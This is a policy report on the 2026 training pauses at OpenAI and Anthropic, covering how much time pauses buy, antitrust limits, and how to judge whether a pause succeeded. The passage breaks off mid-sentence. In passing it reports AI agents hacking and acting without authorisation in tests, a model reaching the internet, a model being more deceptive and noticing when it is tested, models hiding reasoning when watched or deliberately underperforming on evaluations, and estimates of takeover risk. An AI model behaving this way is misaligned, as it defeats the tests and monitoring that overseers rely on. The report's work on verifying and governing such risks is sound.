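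Anthropic has also reassigned staff. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that those moves are indefinite and that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If they stay in their new jobs, the reassignments could slow the company for longer than the six-week pause does.

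Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The last figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate trivial settings problems from flaws that would let someone steal the model weights, and some of the fixes may have come before the delay. Amodei says that companies across the industry are finding flaws on this scale now that AI can search for them.

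Nolan's headline calls this a pause on the model's release, but the article explains that Anthropic delayed training. In August, AFP's report in The Straits Times similarly described Astra as the product of the run OpenAI was holding back, while OpenAI said the run was for future versions of Astra. If reporters who follow the story closely are imprecise about what has stopped, politicians will probably remember even less of the detail.

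| Pause | Stated trigger | What stopped | Length | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The attack, but not the halt |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions during tests | Some hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | The incident in the UK institute's test |
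| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | The Brotli flaw |
| Anthropic, November | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Very little so far |

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has modeled the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. Lifland writes that, in this model, the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of that time. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

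The gap is so large because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay. The company gets a stronger model later, but it loses less than six weeks of progress.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its own research is so far only an experiment, but by the same AI Futures modeling, it would do more if the company kept it up. AI Futures estimates that if the wait continued throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The total delay is shorter than the waits combined because the older model can still do research during each one.

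Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. AI Futures estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which AI Futures acknowledges is generous. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. Another group's model could produce quite different estimates.

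If AI Futures is roughly right, most of the benefit of the November measures, apart from the security work, comes from the practice that Lifland values in the 14-day wait and the example the wait sets. The slowdown then adds almost nothing to *D*, the direct reduction in risk in the formula from the start of this report, so the delay's value depends much more on whether it changes what other companies and governments do.

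### Suspicions about the delay

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether anyone could tell if this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the next few weeks refining them, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would sacrifice a lot of trust for a small gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Those are reasons to think Anthropic is telling the truth, but they would not satisfy a rival government.

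In his September essay, Amodei proposes a better answer, which is to put independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the access employees have. He calls this the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator who could see the company's records of computer use could probably answer the commenter's question quickly. But thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators everything they promised, because the companies also have intellectual property to protect. He still thinks the arrangement does some good.

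Some people also find the timing suspicious. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after listing its shares on 19 November, when it raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. Tech Trenches pointed out that the company's October filing had already warned investors of such a delay, which weakens the cynical view that it waited until they had paid. Another commenter was suspicious because the six-week delay would end around the time a new Congress took its seats.

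Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. METR had also recently seen internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. At twice the earlier rate, a company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before, even if all progress stopped for six weeks.

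None of this proves bad faith. A company can want both to look responsible and to be safe, and a delay that wins back critics protects the model weights just as well. But if Anthropic paused mainly in response to loud criticism in November, rivals with fewer safety-minded employees and critics have less reason to follow its example.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out in July, before either company had announced a pause. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AFP reported that the hacking incidents prompted the letter, although its text mentions only the automation of AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to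 start designing these tools even before the government got involved.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours, and that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result. Roon, an AI commentator who many believe works at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter and hoped that next time the companies would act before anything went wrong. The letter may well have made pausing easier to defend inside the companies. But both companies said they had paused because of the incidents, and they would have needed to fix their test environments even without the letter.

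In his September essay, published after the first two pauses, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and the much faster progress in AI since about the summer, which came from AI models helping to build their successors. He doesn't cite either pause as a reason. He also writes that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models if they had an extra year or two.

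His rivals replied quickly, and Berkowitz reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which is the clearest case in 2026 of one company copying another's restraint. Amodei has long hoped for this kind of imitation, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in it. The commitment OpenAI copied was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. It could still help a later pause, because evaluators already working inside the companies could check whether training has stopped.

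Later in September, six companies signed the White House accord, which Amodei says advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and, until its first deadlines arrive, mostly a promise. It also doesn't ask companies to pause, so it is better evidence of how the incidents and the essay changed the mood than of any precedent effect.

### Two proposals on the same day

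OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

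To place the thresholds, the companies would need a shared measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word of a passage of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probability were one-quarter, the perplexity would be 4, so lower is better. In practice models predict fragments of words, and different models divide text in different ways. Companies would have to test their models on the same secret text and adjust for those differences. Perplexity also mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had to stop in August, can make a model much better at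 hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

In the proposal, Altman and Brockman cite their September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost", as an argument for shared standards that would keep careful companies from falling behind. This is the closest the 2026 record comes to policy feedback. A company that has lost ground by holding back alone gains a reason to want its rivals to hold back too. But The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman had already said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The September pause probably strengthened a view he already held.

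A less friendly reading is that the leading companies are writing rules that suit themselves. OpenAI would measure everyone by a number it already tracks. Amodei's framework requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, all of which a company with thousands of employees can afford more easily than a new one. He acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation for its own benefit. But he also wants any federal law to let states go further and to leave companies liable for the harm they cause, which would be unusual requests from a company seeking protection. thezvi has almost the opposite worry, that a company such as xAI or Meta could formally meet a requirement for risk reports while ignoring its purpose.

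The companies and their critics also disagree about what to coordinate on. Amodei wants government to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which resembles OpenAI's second principle. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, partly because nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to prevent disputes over each model. Altman called his own proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

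### Obstacles that the pauses left in place

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to turn these parallel steps into a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to produce less is a standard example. A good safety reason may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to stop its members from competing on price because competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In its August post, Anthropic also asked for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

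Antitrust law helps explain why the 2026 pauses were unilateral. A company may stop its own work, announce it, and hope that rivals follow, because copying a rival's public decision is not in itself illegal, but it may not agree on dates with them. Governments can make exceptions. In 2020, American officials used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate their response to Covid with some protection from antitrust claims. A joint pause on AI would need similar protection or a law requiring the pause, so more unilateral pauses cannot remove this obstacle by themselves.

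The pauses have not obviously influenced Washington either. Treasury Secretary Bessent objected that China would not pause, and changes two American companies made to their own training runs do not address that objection. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. If restrictions pass next year, an election will explain them at least as well as the delay does.

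China has little reason to see the pauses as an offer. Amodei's September plan combines coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls", and he wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to slow down from a position of strength. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post similarly suspected that American companies had become more willing to slow down because Chinese developers were falling behind, now that the companies had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. If he is right, the companies' restraint may not last if their lead shrinks. Amodei welcomes the new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't provide any verification.

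Domestic competition has not stopped either. In August, PYMNTS published an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by each company.

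### Precedent and discredit

The best evidence for a precedent effect is that both companies paused again. OpenAI paused in August and halted more of its work a month later. Anthropic first stopped a few training environments after an accident, then later delayed a whole model without an accident prompting it, which is what Roon had asked for. Practice may have helped, since by September OpenAI's managers knew they could stop reinforcement learning for two weeks and restart it without ruining the company.

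But we would see much the same facts if pausing had no effect on later pauses. A new incident caused OpenAI's second pause, and could have done so however the first one had gone. Between August and November, Anthropic's models became more capable, its critics became louder, and what a thief could steal became more valuable. Any of these changes could explain the delay. The two companies that paused twice had also suffered the most public incidents, so comparing them with companies that didn't pause would be misleading.

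The pauses also do not appear to have discredited anyone so far. Anthropic's shares rose, and Amodei's critics complained mostly that he had done too little. This is a weak test of the fear that false alarms will lead people to dismiss later warnings. Nobody could call the summer pauses false alarms, because the break-ins had already happened, and few people outside the industry lost anything because of the pauses.

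The criticism suggests another way small pauses could do harm. If people who worry about AI conclude that companies announce pauses for show, they may stop giving credit for real ones, which would leave companies with less reason to pause. Disappointment could also lead these people to favor legislation, which might be better for later coordination than another voluntary pause.

Of the four pauses, Anthropic's current delay comes closest to the case Byrnes worried about. It followed no incident, the company will want to keep most of its results secret, and the models it might make safer do not exist yet. It is also only weeks old. If Anthropic starts training in January and the new model behaves well, people who thought the delay was unnecessary and people who thought it worked will both be able to say they were right.

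## What would count as success, and who would judge it

People may keep disagreeing about Anthropic's delay because the company has not tied it to a result that outsiders can check. Amodei wants better alignment and security before training starts, but as Tech Trenches complains, only Anthropic can say when both are good enough.

Whether a pause succeeds depends on what it was for. It might aim to produce safety research, strengthen security and safeguards, slow the growth of capabilities, build institutions such as auditors and laws, or prove that rivals will keep an agreement. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest. For example, a company that spends a six-week pause improving its security may become much harder to steal from without slowing the growth of capabilities at all.

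Sponsors who choose among five aims after a pause can easily find one that looks successful, and critics who choose their test afterwards can just as easily find a failure. If each aim independently has a 20% chance of looking successful through luck alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The table suggests one measure for each aim, with rough estimates of how soon it could show a result.

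| Aim | Measure | When it could show | Who could see it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | How many planted faults researchers can find in test models, before and after | Three months to a year | The team that planted the faults, then readers of its report | Planting easy faults, or claiming work finished before the pause |
| Security and safeguards | How often outside attackers get through, and how fast staff can stop a misbehaving model | Weeks to months | The attackers and an auditor | Hiring weak attackers, or fixing only the attacks they rehearsed |
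| Slower growth in capabilities | Gains on private tests, compared with an earlier forecast | Six months to two years | Evaluators who can test unreleased models | Hiding a model, or training it to do badly on the tests |
| Institutions | Staff, powers and funding still in place a year later | Months for an auditor, years for a law | Anyone | Founding a body with no access, or claiming one that was coming anyway |
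| Rivals' compliance | Share of each rival's chip time that inspectors can account for | Weeks, once inspectors are inside | Inspectors | Using unregistered chips, or relabelling training as permitted work |

### Research that outsiders can recognise

Counting papers is the simplest way to measure safety research, but it is a bad one. Papers that appear during a six-month pause mostly report work done before it, and results from the pause itself may take another year to come out. Researchers who know someone is counting can split one result into three papers. A paper with a method that stops a dangerous behaviour also counts the same as a paper that summarises other people's methods.

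Some safety research also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. The paper suggests setting a limit in advance on how much safety research may increase capabilities during a pause. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would then pay for all the work, while its competitors would get much of the benefit.

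A better measure would be whether researchers can do something they could not do before. Before the pause, an independent team could train hidden faults into 20 models, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and ask safety researchers to find them. After the pause, the team would repeat the exercise with 20 new models of similar difficulty. If the researchers found 6 faults the first time and 14 the second, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 40. A rise from 6 to 8 would be very weak evidence of progress. A politician could understand either result without knowing how the methods work.

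### Security that someone else has tested

Security improvements can show within weeks, so they suit a short pause best. OpenAI has published some figures that an auditor could check. The company has a 30-minute target for alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that, in the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a newer "Control Room" system can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Together, these targets allow roughly an hour from when the monitors detect a problem to when the model stops.

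An hour may be too long to respond when a model can hack other computers. One goal of a pause could be to cut the response time to ten minutes, which an auditor could measure in an unannounced drill. This would be much more informative than a count of repairs, like Anthropic's figure of 18,000. A company could still pass the drill with a model it doesn't use. Alaga and Schuett note that outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. They suggest recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that anyone with access can check that the tested model is the deployed one.

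### Slower than what?

To say that a pause slowed AI, the judge needs a forecast of how fast AI would otherwise have improved. Suppose a test score normally rises by *g* points a month, and rises by Δ points during a pause of *T* months. The delay is

*T* − Δ/*g*.

If the score normally rises by 1.2 points a month but rises by only 3 points during a six-month pause, the companies made 2.5 months' worth of progress and lost 3.5 months. If the pace would have risen to 2.4 points a month without the pause, they lost 4.75 months. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, so the choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Sponsors will prefer a high forecast of progress without a pause, because it makes the pause look more effective.

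The score itself is also open to dispute. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and Altman and Brockman later adopted it in their own proposal. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. When it reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems that the company had been giving them. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

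This measure would have been badly misleading over some periods. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining, so someone who judged by perplexity alone would have thought the company had almost paused. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists this weakness himself. OpenAI takes its figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

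The AI Futures Project would combine many public tests into one index and add some private ones. Companies might train their models to underperform, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

### Institutions and compliance

It is easy to check whether a new regulator exists, but one can't be set up within six months. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog notes that writing a federal rule in the United States routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which companies can sue to block it. It is therefore fair to judge a short pause only on earlier steps, such as a draft rule, a budget and inspectors based at the companies.

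Sponsors should not get credit for institutions that would have been created anyway. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The companies made that plan two months before Amodei announced his delay, so if the authority opens on time, the delay won't be the cause.

Compliance is easiest to measure in chip time. Suppose a rival has 100,000 registered chips, and inspectors can account for 97% of their use over six months. The remaining 3% is equivalent to 3,000 chips running the whole time, or 18,000 chip-months. Fithian's lower estimate is that training GPT-6 Astra took 400,000 chip-months, so the unexplained use is less than a twentieth of what a similar run would need. This would be good evidence of compliance if the rival had no secret chips and no way to train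 a similar model with far less chip time.

Slower progress by a rival is weaker evidence of success. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese developers would probably slow down during an American pause even if they were trying to race, and an American official could mistake this slowdown for restraint.

### Gains that have to stay secret

A company that has to keep a repair secret can still create evidence for others to check later. Before starting the repair, it could give an independent judge a dated description of the flaw and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When disclosure becomes safe, perhaps two years later, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that the company had not invented the flaw afterwards. Until then, the judge could say how serious the flaw was and whether the repair worked.

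Comparing a new model with one already in use can also help outsiders understand a danger they can't see for themselves, because a comparison is easier to grasp than a score. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to exceed its instructions. Outsiders had to trust OpenAI's tests, but they could understand why the company had held the model back.

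### What to settle before a pause

Sponsors should start by stating the pause's purpose and the danger they have in mind. If nothing goes wrong during the pause, that is much weaker evidence against people who said they were preparing for later models than against people who warned about current ones. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses a useful form for such a claim: if a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y, and will delay if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get it to do so.

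Karnofsky would pair each capability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Most current tests are much easier, so passing one doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with its biology tests. The hardest tests are slow and expensive, so sponsors would need to design them before the pause.

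The sponsors should record a baseline score on each measure shortly before the pause and give it to the judge, along with the forecast and the exact test conditions. They should also say how many aims the pause must meet to count as a success, and which of them are essential.

The judge should have nothing to gain from the verdict. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not decide alone what is safe enough, and that government, academia and civil society should help set and oversee the limits. Such a judge may be hard to find. METR has the technical skill and some access, but relying on one small organisation everywhere would be risky. A standards authority founded by three AI companies would have the access but less independence. Campaigners who had demanded the pause would be biased towards calling it a success.

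A judge also needs to see the documents that employees use. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. A law establishing a pause could give the judge a budget, access to internal records, a deadline, and the right to publish a verdict without a company's permission. Companies could remove trade secrets from the published verdict, but not its conclusion.

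### Rules for finding nothing

Sponsors need to say in advance what they will conclude if the tests find no danger, and this depends on how good the tests are. If the chance of a serious hidden fault was *r* before testing, and the tests would catch such a fault with probability *d*, the chance after a clean result is

*r*(1 − *d*) / [*r*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *r*],

assuming that the tests never raise a false alarm. With *r* at 20%, tests that catch 90% of faults reduce it to about 2%, but tests that catch only 20% reduce it to about 17%. The planted faults give a rough estimate of *d*. It will probably be too high, because a real fault may be subtler than anything the examiners thought of planting.

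A reasonable rule would be to treat a finding of no danger as reassuring only if the tests had caught at least 80% of the planted faults. The sponsors would then have to say publicly that the risk from the tested models looked lower than they had thought. Below 80%, they would call the result inconclusive and could not claim it as a success. If researchers tried to develop a safeguard and failed, the sponsors would report that as a failure rather than as a finding of no danger.

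If no danger turns up, a pause is easier to defend when some of the work done during it was worth doing anyway. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend choosing policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. Losing months of training fails this test, but better protection against theft passes it, because thieves want model weights whether or not AI could destroy the world.

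### Dates, conditions and doubt

A fixed end date for a pause reassures people who fear a permanent ban, but a company can wait for that date without making any progress on safety. Its staff can keep preparing the next training run and start it when the pause ends, without breaking the agreement.

A condition prevents this, but the party that wants to resume may be the one that declares it met. When OpenAI held back its largest run in August, it wanted "more evidence of alignment" but did not say how much would be enough, and it restarted the run ten days later. It may have found good evidence in that time, but outsiders could not tell whether it had or had only become impatient.

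Pachocki's proposal has a similar gap. Developers would agree not to exceed a capability limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to reach "a certain concrete milestone", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. If researchers never build one, the limit could last forever.

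The risk that a pause never ends depends on how likely its condition is to be met. Suppose a judge reviews the pause every six months and has the same chance each time of finding that the condition holds. The pause lasts one year on average if that chance is 50%, and five years if it is 10%. If the sponsors allow at most three reviews, the chance that the pause ends without its condition being met is 12.5% at the higher odds and 73% at the lower. Sponsors who privately expect odds near 10% should choose an easier condition or say openly that they want a long pause.

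A workable rule sets a date by which the judge must decide whether a condition has been met. It also limits the number of extensions the sponsors can allow, to avoid a repeat of the H5N1 researchers' 60-day pause, which lasted a year. Someone also has to decide what happens if the judge cannot reach a verdict. Companies benefit from withholding evidence if training resumes automatically, while opponents of AI benefit from endlessly requesting more tests if it stays stopped.

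Safety tests may usually be inconclusive. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* says that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, so good behaviour in a test was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule for inconclusive results could have required another round of tests, then a limited release if those were also inconclusive.

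### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out one of the most detailed plans for a conditional pause. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developer and outside experts then investigate the model and add safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

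Besides pausing training, developers stop releasing the model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the safety threshold stricter than the danger threshold, so that work can resume only after the model passes harder and more varied tests than the ones it first failed. This would stop a developer from making one small change, passing the original test and carrying on.

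They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who checks the companies and who lets them resume.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides on resuming | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Nobody can enforce it |
| Agreement among developers | The developers | The developers together | Antitrust law, and a company may pay the penalty and continue |
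| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | It gives one organisation great power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require such pauses, but they find the shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor could tell every company about a failed test, so the companies wouldn't have to discuss their plans with one another. This may not make the arrangement legal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection and that companies may need the government's help.

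The scheme's main advantage for later coordination is that each pause starts with a specific failed test. The public can learn what the model did and which safeguard is missing, so the pause is less likely to seem unfounded. Alaga and Schuett still worry that false alarms would make later warnings less credible. They think the 2023 open letter contributed to a backlash because sceptics saw a gap between models' abilities and the dangers people were warning about.

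The scheme also gives companies reasons to cheat. A company that has fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might trigger one to hold its rivals back. Developers could train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest secret test questions and long tests that involve people, but they leave it to others to set the danger threshold. In their survey evidence, 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but those experts may disagree about which capabilities are dangerous enough.

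The pauses of 2026 loosely followed the first half of this scheme, except that real incidents prompted them instead of failed tests. But rivals did not pause in response, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

### Safety cases or limits on computing power

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stricter way to decide whether training should continue. It wants developers to work towards safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, a developer might argue that the model is unlikely to try to escape, that it could not get out if it tried, and that staff would notice in time, and would need evidence for each claim.

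The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should check their training tasks for ways to cheat, have AI agents attack the closed environments in which models train, and keep records that a model can't alter. They should also set a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block further progress if the model exceeds it. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

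OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was requiring one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before its release. A group of OpenAI's own advisers may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The safety reviews are a real exit condition, but the judges still belong to the organisation that wants to train the model.

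The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use to improve their models. One version of its August proposal would require them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. An auditor can check these percentages without deciding whether a model is safe. The limit would also apply equally to every company, so a hostile government would find it harder to use against one it disliked.

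But in August the group still thought that a well-run system of safety cases would be better. A fixed limit gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak, but the danger is greatest later. It also gives companies no reason to choose a safer design or withdraw a model that misbehaves. By December, Lifland was recommending limits on research computing and pointing to the group's newer argument that safety cases are not the right way to pace AI at present. He still wants government to be able to block individual models.

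The quality of the judges matters so much because a small error in estimating monthly risk grows large over time, and nobody can yet reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project suggests that careful regulation might reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, with each of three companies contributing roughly 1% a month. If those risks are independent, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the assessors are wrong and the true figure is 3% a month, the total over the same period is about 79%, which is higher than the 75% estimated for going at full speed.

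A limit on computing power is the better test of whether companies slowed down, but a safety case is better for deciding whether they should speed up again. A pause could use both: inspectors would check computing power during the pause, and independent assessors would review a safety case before the pause ends.

### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement sets the most demanding condition for resuming development, because its ban on superintelligence would last until there was both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Companies could not end the ban by themselves, and it would not expire while the safety problem remained unsolved.

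The statement defines neither test. If consensus meant 90% of AI researchers, a small group of determined sceptics could keep the ban in place for decades, whereas at 60%, superintelligence could go ahead while two in five experts thought it unsafe. The result would also depend on who counted as an expert, since many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them.

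Public support is easier to measure, but it isn't evidence of safety. After several quiet years, people might support superintelligence because they had stopped worrying. They might also reject a safe system because they feared for their jobs. Requiring public support makes more sense as a condition of legitimacy, on the view that people should have a say in whether to take a risk that affects everyone.

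Governments could make both tests more definite. Each year, they could ask a fixed panel of researchers, including some without ties to AI companies, the same question about a specific plan. They could require that 80% of the panel put the risk of losing control below an agreed figure, and that each national legislature then hold a vote. The 80% threshold and the risk figure would be political choices. A six-month pause on today's models could hardly meet such a standard, so its sponsors would be unwise to use the statement's language.

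### Scoring Anthropic's delay

On the five aims, the evidence about Anthropic's delay in December 2026 looks like this.

| Aim | Evidence so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | More than 100 extra staff moved to safety work; no result that outsiders have tested | Unknown |
| Security and safeguards | Restricted computing clusters and 18,000 reported fixes | Probably some progress, unverified |
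| Slower growth in capabilities | An estimated delay of 2 to 3 days | Close to zero |
| Institutions | A 14-day waiting rule inside the company, but no new outside body | Very little |
| Rivals' compliance | No rival agreed to stop | Not tested |

This standard is harsher than judging Anthropic by its own goals. The company wanted better security and alignment, and it did not promise to restrain its rivals or build a regulator. A six-week delay could fully succeed in protecting model weights and still score badly on most of the table. But Anthropic also hopes that others will follow its example, and they will want to know what the delay achieved before they copy it.

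Outsiders have some evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in its share prospectus would carry legal risk. However, no one outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts.

Anthropic could still improve the security score before January. It could sort the 18,000 fixes by seriousness, have outside attackers repeat an earlier attempt to reach the model weights, and let an evaluator publish both results. It could do something similar for alignment. Mathur reports that the company now assesses whether major new training methods are safe and easy to monitor before adopting them. An evaluator could say how many methods Anthropic has rejected or changed as a result, without describing the methods.

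The company may also extend the delay if Amodei is disappointed with its progress. Some people would take an extension as proof that he meant what he said, and others as proof that six weeks had achieved nothing. If Anthropic published its security target now, people would at least know which target it had missed if it extended the delay.

### Criteria for a six-month pause

In this invented example, Congress passes a law under which the five leading American developers pause together from July to December 2027. They stop pretraining and reinforcement learning on frontier models but continue to serve customers and do approved safety research.

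The sponsors say in June that they do not expect current models to cause a catastrophe. They think there is a 10% chance that at least one of these models has a hidden fault that would let it evade control. The main purpose of the pause is to develop better tests and defences before companies build the next generation. An independent examiner, with public funding and access to every company's records, agrees to these criteria:

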